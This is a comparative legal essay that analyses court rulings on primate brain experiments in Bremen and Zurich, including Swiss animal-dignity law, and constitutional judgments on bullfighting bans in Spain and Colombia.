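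The commissioner concluded that the monkeys as a whole bore a severe cumulative burden. Her method can be shown with invented figures. If the operations score 5 points and the water restriction 4, the calculation starts at 5. If repeated surgery adds one point and months of water restriction add another, the total is 7, and two moderate burdens together count as severe.

The court did not accept this conclusion, for several reasons:

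- The Act requires the authority to use the current state of scientific knowledge, which the judges defined as what the great majority of specialists accept. The commissioner had presented her system at conferences and published it in a peer-reviewed journal, but she herself called it the first of its kind.
- In her first report she did not explain how she awarded the points or why severe began at 7. A later report explained more, but still left questions open.
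- She borrowed the method of adding up operations from the rules for grading human disability. Those rules combine impairments that a person has at the same time, not burdens spread over a lifetime.
- She relied on a leaflet from the German society for laboratory animal science to argue that three moderate burdens add up to a severe one. The leaflet concerns symptoms that people observe in an animal, such as its breathing or the state of its coat, and not procedures.
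- She acknowledged that German scientists classed such experiments as moderate, and at first did not explain why she disagreed.

The objections to the points themselves are convincing, but the demand for a generally accepted method is a problem. The courts require authorities to take accumulated burdens into account, but the commissioner wrote that no suitable instrument for measuring them existed. If the judges insist on an established method, nobody can prove an accumulated burden until specialists agree on one. The judges did accept that several burdens together may weigh more than the worst of them alone, and left the matter to the main proceedings.

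The authority may have a simpler way to argue that the monkeys' suffering is severe. Under the directive, moderate suffering that lasts a long time counts as severe, so the authority would not need points to establish this. It would have to show that the monkeys suffer for long periods, not only after operations or during sessions. The court mentioned this rule when it interpreted "significant" pain, but did not discuss it in connection with the commissioner's score.

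A pathologist who examined the heads of five of Kreiter's dead monkeys could not settle the matter either. She found injuries that might have hurt, but to tell whether they had, she would have needed to know how the animals had behaved and what medicines they had received.

The judges nevertheless moved slightly towards the authority's position. In 2012, when Germany had not yet implemented the directive, the burden had counted as moderate at most. Since the directive lists opening the skull as an example of a moderate burden, the judges now regard the burden as at least moderate, but they see insufficient evidence that it is severe.

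### An expert with an appearance of bias

Another expert, a biologist and primate researcher, had observed the monkeys in the laboratory and also found a severe burden. The court disregarded her entire report because of her work for an association that wants to abolish all animal experiments. She had worked there as a political officer, and in May 2023 the German parliament's lobby register listed her as a representative of the association. She became one of its managing directors in January 2024, a few months after writing the report.

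The judges only had to find that a reasonable person in Kreiter's position had objective grounds to doubt the expert's impartiality, not that she was actually biased. The authority replied that experts may hold firm views on their subject. The judges agreed, but they objected to her apparent rejection of parliament's decision to allow animal experiments under certain conditions, not to her scientific opinions. Someone who rejects that decision might grade the suffering as high as possible to prevent a permit.

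The authority then asked the court at least to use what she had seen. The judges refused because anyone who describes an animal's behaviour also interprets it. That is strict, since a description of a monkey's movements is easier to check than a grade, but her report gave the judges no way to separate description from interpretation. They were more lenient with the commissioner. Her office requires her to speak for animals within the law, so the office alone did not make her appear biased. The judges noted, however, that she had also given the authority arguments for refusing the permit.

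### A report that changed before it was signed

In 2024 the court had criticised the authority for not obtaining an expert opinion on the importance of the research. The authority then commissioned one from a professor, who rated it as low or medium at most. The judges reconstructed from the authority's file how this report came about:

1. On 19 July 2024 the professor told the authority that he had ethical concerns about research on the minds of living monkeys, and asked whether this attitude was suitable for the task.
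2. The authority replied three days later that his assessment met with "open ears", and gave him the commission.
3. On 16 September he sent an unsigned version. Somebody, apparently at the authority, highlighted passages in it, including those on his ethical concerns.
4. On 13 October he sent the signed report. He wrote that he had deleted all explicit references to ethical concerns.

The file contains no message asking him to make the changes. The judges still thought the obvious assumption was that he and the authority had agreed on them. They suspected that the authority wanted to make the report more persuasive, because the court had warned in April 2024 that an expert who exceeds his task may appear biased.

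Judges normally trust a report commissioned by an authority more than one commissioned by a private party, because the law obliges the authority to investigate impartially. Here the court treated the authority's report much like a private one. It also criticised the choice of experts, because on the question of importance the authority had approached only scientists suggested by an association opposed to animal experiments.

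The authority had also withheld material that favoured Kreiter. It did not give the professor the 2011 report, which predicted significant progress in understanding the brain, or a 2022 report concluding that the findings were likely to be relevant to humans. It asked him to take Kreiter's grants into account but sent him no information about them, so he wrote that he could say nothing definite about them.

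These procedural failures do not show that the professor was wrong about the research. In this case, choosing sympathetic experts left the court without usable evidence on either side of the balance. That benefited the researcher, although an authority convinced that an experiment is cruel may think such a choice helps the animals.

### Weighing two possible errors

A court normally grants an interim order only if the applicant shows that he is probably entitled to what he seeks and that the matter is urgent. Kreiter could not show that he was probably entitled to the permit, because the judges could not tell whether the experiment was ethically justifiable. But if waiting threatens serious and irreparable harm, and the court cannot clarify the facts in time, the constitutional guarantee of effective legal protection may require the judges to weigh the harm of wrongly granting the order against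 the harm of wrongly refusing it.

| Possible error | The 16 monkeys already in use | Surgery on the 10 new monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| The court allows it, and Kreiter later loses the main case | The monkeys bear further burdens that nobody can undo, but most have already had the head operations | Monkeys undergo irreversible skull operations for an unlawful experiment |
| The court refuses it, and Kreiter later wins the main case | The monkeys lose their training, tissue changes ruin recording sites, and Kreiter loses comparable data, grants and staff | Little harm at first, because new monkeys need six to twelve months to settle in and train |
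| Interim result | Allowed | Forbidden |

For the existing monkeys, the judges considered the harm to research more serious. For the new ones, they based a compromise on Article 20a that allows Kreiter to buy and train them and examine them without surgery. He objected that he might train animals he could never use, but the judges replied that everyone who relies on an interim order takes such a risk. The order applies until five months after the court serves its judgment in the main case, unless the refusal becomes final earlier.

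The comparison is a sensible way to limit irreparable harm, but it favours experiments that are already running. The longer a researcher has worked with his animals, the more he loses through an interruption, and the more of their suffering is already over. A first-time applicant with ten untrained monkeys would have had a much weaker case. The comparison also barely covers the burdens that continue, such as water restriction and the hours the animals spend with their heads fixed in place.

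The comparison of the two possible errors also depended partly on the merits. In 2024 the judges gave animal protection less weight because the 2012 judgment had graded the burden on the animals as moderate at most and the authority had produced no sound evidence to the contrary. An authority that investigates badly therefore cannot prove that the experiment is unlawful, and the court also assumes a lower burden on the animals when it compares the errors.

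The reasoning on the new monkeys was also outdated by 2026. The judges had expected the authority to decide on Kreiter's objection before the new animals were fully trained, but the decision took 13 months. The judges still kept the restriction in March 2026 because Kreiter had offered no new reasons why he already needed the operations. The restriction matters more as time passes, since he had told the court that some of his monkeys were old and would soon have to leave the experiment. A lasting ban on surgery would therefore gradually shrink the experiment.

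### Retirement before judgment

Either side could appeal the March 2026 order within two weeks. By early December 2026, no decision on an appeal and no judgment in the main case was known. Three of the five years for which Kreiter had requested the permit were over by then, so the interim orders have in effect decided the dispute for those years.

The research will probably end when Kreiter retires. *Ende der ungeliebten Affenforschung* (Schirrmeister, 2026), a commentary in the newspaper taz, reports that he will do so in the spring of 2030. According to a report by Bremen's senator for science, Henrike Müller, the city's macaque research is to stop with his professorship. This is much easier for the state than stopping Kreiter in the permit dispute, where it has to justify limiting the freedom of a scientist who is already at work, whereas a future applicant has no right to a professorship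 in macaque research.

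## The dignity of animals and macaque research in Zurich

A year before Bremen first refused Kreiter a permit, the canton of Zurich stopped two brain experiments on macaques. Unlike Bremen, Zurich won in court, partly because Swiss law gives the authorities more room to weigh animal protection against research. The Swiss judges also drew on the dignity of the creature, a concept that German law lacks and that the Swiss constitution mentions only in its article on gene technology.

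### From a constitutional word to a legal test

The Swiss Animal Protection Act of 2005 defines an animal's dignity as its inherent worth, which people must respect when they deal with it. Someone disregards this dignity if he puts the animal under strain that overriding interests do not justify. The Act names these forms of strain in particular:

- pain, suffering, harm or fear
- humiliation
- a major change to the animal's appearance or abilities
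- excessive instrumentalisation, which means treating the animal too much as a mere tool

Older law already covered the first item. The government called the others the "purely ethical" part of dignity because they do not depend on what the animal feels. In *VB.2016.00048*, the canton's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich (2017), held that an animal need not be aware of a violation of this kind. Otherwise the new items would cover only cases where the animal feels worse, which the first item already covers. The standard example is injecting dye into aquarium fish, whereas clipping a poodle is too slight and temporary to count.

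An experiment can therefore impair a monkey's dignity and still be lawful. The researcher disregards that dignity only when the strain on the animal outweighs the interests in favour of the experiment.

### How a researcher gets a permit

1. The researcher applies to the canton's veterinary office. She must show that the experiment serves an accepted purpose, such as human health or knowledge of basic life processes, and that neither a method without animals nor a less highly developed species would do.
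2. The experiment receives a degree of severity from 0 to 3. According to the University of Zurich's *Animal Research in Numbers*, degree 1 means slight and brief pain, and also covers animals that researchers anaesthetise and kill to remove tissue. Degree 2 covers moderate but brief strain, or slight strain that lasts longer. Severe strain counts as degree 3, and so does moderate strain over a medium or long period.
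3. The cantonal commission on animal experiments examines applications that involve strain. It is a body of experts independent of the veterinary office, and animal protection organisations must have representatives on it. Zurich's has eleven members.
4. The veterinary office weighs the expected knowledge against the strain and decides. If it departs from the commission's recommendation, it has to explain why.

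In Zurich, the commission can appeal against a permit it opposes, and so can any three of its members acting together. This right comes from a cantonal act of 1991. It applies only up to the cantonal administrative court, because federal law does not provide for it. A researcher who loses there can appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, but commission members who lose cannot.

### The two experiments of 2006

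Researchers at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, which the University of Zurich shares with the technical university ETH, planned to study how the visual system learns by fixing a holder to the skulls of four rhesus monkeys and inserting a chamber for electrodes. Each monkey would sit in a primate chair with its head fixed, usually for two and a half to three hours, and pull a lever to show whether the lower of two lines on a screen lay to the left or right of the upper one. It would get a few drops of diluted juice for each correct answer and would have no free access to water on test days. After one and a half to two years, the researchers would kill the monkey to see exactly where they had taken their recordings.

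The second experiment was meant to show whether the neocortex, the youngest part of the brain's outer layer, has the same basic wiring in all mammals. It involved 300 rats, 100 cats and 36 rhesus monkeys. Some would die without waking from the anaesthetic. The rest would have tracer substances injected into their brains, wake up, and be given a fatal anaesthetic within two weeks.

The commission recommended by five votes to four, with two abstentions, that the veterinary office refuse both permits. According to NZZ's *Affenversuche bleiben verboten* (2009), it was the first time the commission had based an argument on the dignity of animals. The office granted both permits anyway on 16 October 2006, and the commission appealed, in the second case only on behalf of the monkeys. The canton's health directorate, which supervises the office, sided with the commission in February 2007. The researchers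 lost before the administrative court in 2008 and before the Federal Supreme Court on 7 October 2009.

### Why the Federal Supreme Court upheld the refusal

The Bundesgericht's *BGE 135 II 405* (2009), the Federal Supreme Court's judgment on the learning experiment, has four main steps:

1. Freedom of science and the protection of animals are both in the constitution and have equal rank. The researchers argued that basic research justifies an experiment without any further benefit. The judges replied that research would then win every time, and there would be no point in requiring a permit.
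2. Research that protects human life and health weighs more than knowledge of basic life processes. The researchers had themselves named better rehabilitation for stroke patients as a goal. This benefit was extremely uncertain, so the expected gain weighed relatively little.
3. The strain was high, at degree 3 or possibly 2.
4. These grades are not numbers, so a high strain and a low benefit do not settle the matter by themselves. The monkeys' closeness to humans, in their genes and their senses, did.

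The judges ranked knowledge without any link to human health lowest, so the researchers would have done no better if they had promised no clinical benefit. German courts do not rank research in this way.

The judges based the fourth step mainly on statutes. The old Act of 1978, which still applied to the case, protected vertebrates in general but invertebrates only if the government extended protection to them. It allowed experiments on more highly developed animals only if less developed ones would not do. From this the judges concluded that an animal's strain weighs more the closer the animal is to humans. In Alexy's formula, this closeness raises the abstract weight on the animal's side.

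Dignity was a further reason for the decision. In the parallel case, *2C_422/2008* (2009), published as BGE 135 II 384, the Bundesgericht explained why a concept from gene technology applied to brain research. It reasoned that the constitution tells lawmakers to take account of the dignity of creatures, which is possible only if that dignity already exists, so creatures must have it outside gene technology too. In the learning case the judges added that this dignity is not the same as human dignity, but requires people to think about other living beings in some respects as they do about humans.

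Neither judgment specified how much strain is too much. The Federal Supreme Court emphasised that the authorities have considerable discretion in such a weighing, and that courts should depart from the commission's view only for good reasons. Zurich's health directorate only had to reach a defensible decision, whereas Bremen's authority had to convince the judges.

Even the severity of the Zurich learning experiment was a close question. The Federal Supreme Court wrote that a majority of the commission had chosen degree 3, but the administrative court later recorded a six-to-five vote for degree 2.

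### The permit of 2014

The universities saw the judgments as a de facto ban on using primates in basic research. The cantonal government, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, replied to a question in parliament that the court had decided individual cases and had not forbidden such experiments in principle. The government was right about the law, but Tages-Anzeiger (2015) reported that there had been no primate experiments at the institute for six years.

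The neuroscientist Valerio Mante then applied to study how the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, helps monkeys make decisions that depend on context. He hoped the results would eventually help people with psychiatric disorders. In June 2014, the commission voted seven to four for the experiment, and the veterinary office granted the permit the following month.

The three members nominated by animal protection organisations appealed. After the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich (2015) rejected their appeal, they went to the administrative court. Forschung für Leben (2016), an association that campaigns for biomedical research, warned that all monkey experiments might move abroad.

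The administrative court dismissed the challenge to the permit on 5 April 2017. It compared the application with the learning experiment point by point:

| | Learning experiment, refused | Decision experiment, permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 4 | 2, with a third in reserve |
| Daily session | Usually 2.5 to 3 hours | 1.5 hours on average, 3 at most |
| Training and trials | Up to 24 months | 26 to 32 months, without breaks |
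| Minimum fluid per day | 40 ml per kg of body weight | 20 ml per kg |
| Surgery | Head holder and recording chamber | Head holder and permanent electrodes, possibly a third operation |
| Severity | Degree 3, possibly 2 | Degree 3, a borderline case |
| Hoped-for clinical benefit | Stroke rehabilitation, extremely uncertain | Treatment of schizophrenia, indirect and uncertain |

The judges concluded that the strain was somewhat lower and the benefit at least as great. They reached the first conclusion partly by discounting the lower fluid minimum, because the earlier limit of 40 ml had turned out to be too high to make monkeys work. That explains why researchers wanted a lower limit, but it doesn't make a monkey that gets half as much to drink any less thirsty.

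The judges were readier than those in Bremen to accept a high grade for accumulated strain. The commission had rated the training as degree 1 and the operations and trials as degree 2 each, then voted six to five to rate the whole as degree 3. Under guidance from the federal veterinary office, the worst single strain determines the overall grade. The judges rejected this because the grades are supposed to reflect the actual strain on the animals. The researchers also submitted an expert report from the Bremen litigation, in which a professor at the German Primate Center had found no cumulative effects in the monkeys' behaviour, blood or health. The judges set the report aside because Swiss practice relies on an evaluative estimate rather than such measurements. This approach allows accumulated strain to be counted before there is an agreed way to measure it, but an estimate is harder to check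 than a measurement.

### A metal pin and the question of dignity

The 2017 case also tested the new definition. No case law existed on the purely ethical items, and the commission had voted on them almost without discussion, so the judges examined them afresh.

The first question was whether the head holder, a two-centimetre metal pin anchored in the skull, was a major change to the monkeys' appearance. The judges held that such a change must be lasting and disfiguring, and that disfigurement depends on size and function, not on human taste. The pin was permanent, because the researchers planned to reuse the monkeys or put them down without removing it. It was clearly visible on an animal about 53 centimetres long, and it was meant to stop the monkey from moving its head. Nearly all the factors the judges listed pointed towards a major change, but they decided that the pin was not one and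 hardly explained why.

The judges then asked whether the experiment used the monkeys excessively as tools. The commission's only ethicist thought it did, because the researchers turned the monkeys' special mental abilities against them. The judges conceded that the researchers would win the animals' trust in order to make them act against their own interests, but reasoned that all training does this to some extent and that the experiment did not take up the monkeys' whole lives. They also feared that a low threshold for excessive use would count the same thirst twice, as suffering and as instrumentalisation, and so shift the balance towards animals in a way parliament had not intended when it revised the Act.

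*Bedenkliches Urteil* (2017), in the animal-law magazine Welt der Tiere, argued that the administrative court's ruling clearly contradicted the Federal Supreme Court, which had refused two experiments with very similar methods. Only the learning experiment was very similar, since the monkeys in the other one would not have worked in a chair. The administrative court answered that judicial review provides only a framework, within which refusing one experiment and permitting another can both be lawful.

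That answer is consistent, but it makes the decision depend heavily on who sits on the commission. A narrow majority opposed the experiments in 2006, and a clear majority approved one in 2014. In between, a member of the cantonal parliament asked the government to appoint experts who would act "free of ideology". When the commission voted in 2014, the two universities had jointly proposed seven of the eight members who did not come from animal protection organisations. The judges found this lawful because the Act guarantees the universities adequate representation and sets no upper limit.

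The judges corrected only the order on costs. The cantonal government had ordered the three members to personally pay the costs of their failed appeal and the researchers' compensation, about 6,600 francs in all. The judges made the veterinary office pay instead, because the members had acted as part of a public body. If the order had stood, few members would have appealed again.

### Primate research in Zurich today

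As of September 2017, four young macaques, half-brothers from a Dutch breeding station, were due to arrive in Zurich by the end of the year (Reye, 2017, *Streit um Affenversuche*). The University of Fribourg's *Research at the University of Zürich* lists three current areas of work with rhesus macaques: the prefrontal cortex, social behaviour in a large enclosure, and gentler experimental methods.

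The University of Zurich counted 94 primates of various species in its research in 2025, all at degree 0, which means without pain, suffering, injury or fear, as when researchers watch how marmosets solve problems. The figures do not show whether work like Mante's has ended or was between experiments that year.

The permit procedure may also change. A draft paper from the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences (2025) discusses replacing the cantonal commissions with a single central one, or adding a central commission for especially severe or disputed experiments. This would make decisions more uniform. Whether it would help animals depends on who appoints the members and whether a minority of them keeps the right to appeal.

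### What dignity adds to welfare

Other interests can outweigh animal dignity, but that does not make the concept empty. Freedom of religion can also give way to other interests, and the state must still justify restricting it. Critics object that a dignity which can be outweighed is only welfare under a grander name. They can point out that human dignity, unlike a monkey's, may not be traded against progress in neuroscience. Still, the concept adds something if it brings in considerations that welfare leaves out.

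It does so on paper. Suppose a laboratory could alter a monkey's genes so that the animal no longer minded the chair or the thirst. Someone who counted only suffering would have to welcome this. Under the Swiss definition, the researcher would still need a weighty enough reason, because he would have profoundly changed the animal's abilities and fitted it to his purpose. Gerritsen and Rüttimann point out in *Neue Wege im Tierversuchsrecht* that Swiss legislation does not protect animals' lives as such, and they see dignity as partly making up for this. Some Swiss authors class the routine killing of male chicks as excessive instrumentalisation or as humiliation. Germany's Federal Administrative Court reached a similar objection without the concept of dignity, because the German Act protects life.

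The primate cases give the critics more support. In 2009 the judges could probably have reached the same result from the statutory preference for less developed animals alone. In 2017 they found that none of the purely ethical items in the new definition applied, so it added no weight to the monkeys' side. The legal paper *Güterabwägung bei Tierversuchen* (2011) notes that the written law requires a weighing but leaves the outcome to the authority. Adding an item to the weighing does little for the animals if the authority also decides when that item is serious enough to count.

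Defenders of the concept are also uneasy about how the monkeys won in 2009. Welt der Tiere's *Primaten in der Hirnforschung* (2016) argues that every animal, whether chimpanzee, macaque or mouse, has its own worth and that none ranks above another. The Federal Supreme Court, however, gave the macaques more weight because they resemble humans, and two federal advisory commissions, EKTV and EKAH, gave primates a special position for the same reason and because of their mental abilities. The commission that appealed in the neocortex case did so only for the 36 monkeys, leaving the permit for 300 rats and 100 cats in place. If all animals have equal worth, someone should have appealed for the rats and cats too.

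## Bullfighting and cultural heritage in Spain and Colombia

Scientists in Bremen and Zurich relied on freedom of research, and believers in Flanders on freedom of religion, but people who defend bullfighting mostly rely on culture. A matador can claim a right to artistic expression, and many constitutions also require the state to protect culture. Article 46 of Spain's constitution obliges public authorities to conserve and enrich the historical, cultural and artistic heritage, which gives bullfighting constitutional support. No article mentions animals, so their protection rests only on statutes.

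### The Catalan ban of 2010

A Spanish bullfight has three stages. First a rider wounds the bull with a lance. Then men on foot stick barbed darts, the banderillas, into its back. In the last stage the matador works the bull with a red cloth, the muleta, and kills it with a sword.

In 1988, Catalonia restricted bullfights to places that already had a bullring. A 2003 law barred children under 14 from attending. The full ban began as a popular initiative, a bill that citizens bring before parliament by collecting signatures. The campaign's legal lead later defended the ban in a law journal article, *Análisis jurídico, antecedentes y consecuencias de la Sentencia 177/2016, del Tribunal Constitucional* (Mulà, 2018).

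The Catalan parliament passed the ban as Law 28/2010 of 3 August. Its preamble stated that bullfights objectively mistreat the animal, and that Catalan society had come to see the bull as a living being able to suffer. The ban applied from 2012, according to Diario La Región's *Justicia española anula prohibición de corridas de toros en Cataluña* (2016). People with rights in the business could claim compensation. Parliament exempted the *correbous*, local festivals in which people run with or tease bulls without killing them, when and where they were traditionally held.

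Catalonia held few bullfights by the time it banned them. In 2004 it hosted 28 of Spain's 810. From 2007 its only active ring was in Barcelona, which held 10 to 15 fights a year, about 2% of the national total.

### A dispute about powers

Fifty senators of the conservative Popular Party challenged the ban in October 2010. They argued that it invaded the national government's powers and violated artistic freedom and freedom of enterprise. They also argued that the fighting bull would not exist without bullfighting, and that a parliament which protected the *correbous* could not credibly claim to be acting for the animals.

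While the case was pending, the national parliament passed Law 18/2013. The law defines *tauromaquia* as the knowledge and the artistic, creative and productive activities that come together in the modern bullfight, including the breeding of bulls. It declares *tauromaquia* cultural heritage worthy of protection throughout the country and requires public authorities to conserve it.

Spain's constitutional court annulled the ban on 20 October 2016. The Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 177/2016* (2016) has four main steps:

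1. Catalonia has exclusive power over public shows and over animal protection. Together these powers could in principle cover a ban on one type of show for the animals' sake.
2. The state and the regions share power over culture. Article 149.2 of the constitution makes the service of culture an essential duty of the state, which has to look after the common heritage above all.
3. The national parliament exercised this power when it declared bullfighting to be heritage. Judges have to review a regional law against the limits that apply when they decide, so it does not matter that the Catalan ban came first.
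4. A region may think differently about bullfighting, but it may not make it impossible for the state to preserve the tradition there. A ban has exactly this effect.

Because the judges annulled the ban for lack of legislative power, they did not examine artistic freedom or freedom of enterprise. They therefore did not decide whether a bullfighter's rights outweigh the protection of bulls, or whether the national parliament itself could ban bullfighting.

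In its 2016 judgment, Spain's Constitutional Court wrote that the duty to conserve heritage does not protect every traditional show unconditionally, and that authorities must properly weigh other values against it, but the court did not do this weighing itself. The passage follows, almost word for word, a 1998 judgment in which Spain's Supreme Court upheld Catalonia's older restrictions. Juan Antonio Xiol Ríos, who drafted the 1998 judgment, sat on the Constitutional Court in 2016 and dissented.

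In *Toros*, the Catalan jurist Joan Ridao criticises the judges for not analysing the regulation of animal protection. In a longer article, Ridao Martín explains that, in practice, the state can displace the regions' powers to preserve bullfighting because both share power over culture. In *La inconstitucionalidad de la prohibición de las corridas de toros*, Fernández Rodríguez (2016) recalls his newspaper article against the ban, titled "Culture is beyond the law". Taken literally, that title is also an objection to the 2013 law, in which a parliament decided what counts as Spanish culture.

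### The dissents of 2016

Three of the eleven judges dissented. Adela Asua and Fernando Valdés Dal-Ré argued that Article 149.2 had never before given the state a power to legislate, and that the majority had replaced a clear test with a vague one. Normally a regional law is void if it contradicts a national rule. They saw no contradiction here, because the 2013 law does not require bullfights to be held everywhere or in any minimum number. People in Catalonia could still breed fighting bulls and run bullfighting schools.

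This objection is strong because a duty to conserve a tradition nationwide does not obviously include a duty to practise it in every region. On the majority's own account of the shared powers, the state was also free to promote bullfighting in the regions that wanted it.

Xiol thought the question of powers hid a conflict between two cultures, one that seeks a new relationship with other sentient beings and one that celebrates human courage and intelligence in mastering an animal. Since neither the state's power nor the region's automatically prevailed, he wanted the judges to weigh the two. He supported animal protection with Article 13 TFEU and the German amendment of 2002, because the Spanish constitution had no such provision. He accepted that culture is a constitutional interest, but argued that it deserves protection only as far as people in a given territory identify with it. He argued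 that the small number of bullfights in Catalonia and 22 years of increasingly strict laws showed that most Catalans did not identify with bullfighting.

He also pointed out that the state had never objected to the Canary Islands' 1991 animal protection law, which left no room for bullfights but exempted cockfights. He was sure that the senators would have lost if the court had decided before November 2013. That seems right on the majority's reasoning, since the law that decided the case was passed three years after the ban, during the six years the court took to rule.

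### A bullfight without blood

The 2016 judgment still allowed the regions to regulate how bullfights take place and to set requirements for the special care of the bull. The Balearic parliament tried to use this power in August 2017 with a law that allowed bullfights only in a new form.

| | Traditional bullfight | Balearic bullfight |
|---|---|---|
| **Lance and horses** | A mounted man wounds the bull | No horses in the ring |
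| **Banderillas** | Men on foot place them in the bull's back | Forbidden |
| **End of the fight** | The matador kills the bull in public | The bull returns to the pens after ten minutes |
| **Number of bulls** | Usually six | At most three |
| **Weight in top-class rings** | No such narrow band | 460 to 480 kg |

The prime minister challenged the law as a disguised ban on bullfighting. In March 2018 the constitutional court lifted the suspension that the challenge had triggered, noting that the law did not forbid bullfights in general. On 13 December it annulled nearly every contested provision.

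In *STC 134/2018* (2018), the Tribunal Constitucional asked whether people would still recognise the Balearic show as a bullfight. The judges identified the features that all the national and regional bullfighting regulations shared when parliament declared bullfighting cultural heritage, which were the three stages and the killing of the bull. Only comic bullfighting was bloodless. They also cited the dictionary of the Royal Spanish Academy, which defines *lidiar*, to fight a bull, as dodging its charges until one kills it. On this view, a region that removes two of the stages and the killing has abolished the institution.

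Four of the twelve judges dissented. Valdés, now joined by María Luisa Balaguer, objected that the court had used a doctrine meant for institutions in the constitution, such as local self-government or marriage, to protect something the constitution does not mention. They also objected that the court had applied the doctrine more rigidly to bullfighting than to marriage. In 2012 it had let parliament open marriage to same-sex couples because the shared image of an institution changes with society, but now it protected the bullfight only in the form set by current regulations.

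Cándido Conde-Pumpido accepted the 2016 ruling but read it as forbidding only a ban. He argued that if every deviation from custom were unconstitutional, nothing would remain of the power to regulate that the court had granted two years earlier. He called outlawing cultural divergence a sign of weakness.

Xiol drafted the majority's judgment but again dissented from it. His best argument was that the state had once preferred to drop one of the three "essential" stages rather than let more horses die, and the spectacle had remained a bullfight. In the 1920s lance riders' horses often died in the ring, and in June 1928 the government made padding compulsory for them. Where a ring was too small to use the padding safely, organisers could hold the fight without the lance stage.

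Xiol also proposed a compromise in which the judges would strike out only the words that made the new form compulsory, so that promoters on the islands could choose between a bloodless show and a traditional one. Andrés Ollero, who agreed with the majority and mocked the law at length, thought the islands could still stage shows with live bulls as long as they did not call them bullfights, and suggested something like an "ecological bull catwalk". The surviving rule in the contested article requires breeders to enter the bulls in the register of their breed.

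### The one time the judges weighed welfare

The Balearic law also required promoters to buy bulls from the nearest ranch, to keep the journey as short as possible. The government objected that this favoured some breeders over others and divided the national market. The court applied a proportionality test only to this rule.

- Legitimate aim: the national law on market unity does not list animal welfare among the reasons for restricting trade, but EU law recognises it, and the judges read the Spanish list broadly enough to include it.
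- Suitability: a shorter journey limits the animals' suffering.
- Necessity: the rule failed here. The regional government had argued that hauliers left the bulls without water, food and rest, but existing transport rules already forbid this, and officials could enforce them. Distance is also only one cause of suffering among many.

The judges' reasoning on necessity is sound, and it shows how they might have dealt with the rest of the law. They gave weight to the bull's welfare during transport but not in the ring. When they assessed the ban on the lance and the sword, they asked how it would affect a cultural institution, but not how much pain it would prevent or whether a milder reform would have served both sides.

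Animal protection gives way because the national parliament, not the Spanish court, ranked culture above it, and a regional parliament may disagree only up to a point. If the national parliament repealed its 2013 law, much of the reasoning in both judgments would no longer apply.

Campaigners therefore turned to that law. A popular initiative with the slogan "It's not my culture" gathered more than the 500,000 signatures it needed to reach the national parliament. In October 2025 the Congress of Deputies, the lower house, refused to begin debating the bill in detail. The Popular Party and the far-right Vox voted against it, and the Socialists abstained.

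### How Colombia's judges found a duty to protect animals

The Colombian constitution has no clause on animals either, but the Constitutional Court has derived constitutional protection for them. Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia C-468/24* (2024) summarises the reasoning and applies it to cosmetic surgery on animals. A 1989 statute treated removing or altering part of a living animal as cruelty unless it was done for one of several listed reasons, including technical, scientific and "aesthetic" ones. A citizen, Camilo Montero, asked the court to strike out the word "aesthetic". Unlike in Germany, any citizen of Colombia can challenge a statute without claiming to be harmed by it.

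The court bases the duty on three articles and one further idea:

- Article 8 obliges the state and all persons to protect the nation's cultural and natural riches.
- Article 79 guarantees a healthy environment, and Article 95 obliges citizens to care for it. Animals are part of that environment.
- Human dignity supports the duty, because beings who have dignity also have obligations towards those with whom they share their surroundings.

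In the case law that Montero relied on, the duty covers each animal as a sentient being, not only the survival of its species. Germany's environmental clause did not extend that far until it was amended in 2002.

The court calls animal protection a constitutional principle of special relevance, not a fundamental right. The judges think disputes about animals require careful weighing because people and animals live together in many different ways. A principle allows this weighing because it doesn't dictate a fixed result. It also lets the court avoid deciding whether an animal can hold a right. Montero didn't need to represent any particular dog, because he brought the case under his own right as a citizen to challenge statutes.

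On 7 November 2024 the court struck out the exception for procedures done for aesthetic reasons. Clipping a dog's ears or cutting its vocal cords can cause intense pain, and the benefit to people was either nil or constitutionally irrelevant. The court therefore rejected the exception because of its aim, before any balancing. Trimming fur or claws remains lawful because the tissue is dead.

Bullfighting is a harder case because Article 8 of Colombia's Constitution protects cultural and natural riches in the same sentence, so both opponents and supporters of bullfighting can cite it.

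### The exemption for tradition

The 1989 statute also exempted seven kinds of bull events and cockfights from its penalties. The exempt events included *corralejas*, in which a crowd enters an improvised ring with bulls, and *coleo*, in which riders chase a bull and throw it by the tail. According to the Gaceta del Congreso (2025), the official journal of Colombia's Congress, the court had already rejected a challenge to the national bullfighting regulations in 2005 and accepted that bullfights are "an artistic expression of the human being".

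On 30 August 2010, in judgment C-666/10, the court kept the exemption but imposed conditions:

- It lasts only until Congress decides otherwise, and in the meantime the authorities must regulate the events so as to remove or soften the cruellest acts.
- Organisers may hold the events only in municipalities where they are a regular, periodic and uninterrupted tradition.
- They may hold them only on the occasions when they usually take place.
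- No other activity that harms animals may claim the exemption.
- Municipalities may not spend public money on building facilities solely for these events.

Draft rules that the bullfighting magazine Aplausos (2025) published still give the same reason for the exemption, which is that the activities are cultural expressions.

Colombia's 2010 ruling allows cruelty on cultural grounds only where the tradition is alive. France's constitutional council took the same approach in 2012, when it upheld the exemption of bullfights from the crime of cruelty in places with an unbroken local tradition. Xiol cited both rulings against his Spanish colleagues. If culture is to count at all, the local test is better because it limits the exemption to places where people would lose something, and it keeps the practice from spreading. Spain's law, by contrast, protects bullfighting equally in Seville and in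 a town that has never had a ring.

The local test raises the question of who may end a tradition. In 2012 Gustavo Petro, then mayor of Bogotá, stopped bullfights in the city's Santamaría ring. The bullfighting company that used the ring went to court, and Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *T-296-13* (2013) ordered the city to restore the ring for bullfights. The judges reasoned that a mayor could not abolish bullfights because the national legislature had defined and regulated them in a 2004 statute. As in Catalonia, the attempt to stop bullfighting failed because the authority behind it lacked the power to do so, although the Colombian judges also relied on freedom of artistic expression.

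In January 2016 Colombia's Congress criminalized serious cruelty to animals and again exempted the traditional events. In February 2017, in C-041/17, the Constitutional Court struck down this exemption but delayed the effect for two years so that Congress could pass a new law. Without one, bullfighters would have risked prosecution. In August 2018 the court annulled this part of its judgment for disregarding the binding 2010 decision. It did not conclude that unrestricted bullfighting was compatible with animal protection. In 2019 it again referred to the conditions of 2010, which left the decision with Congress.

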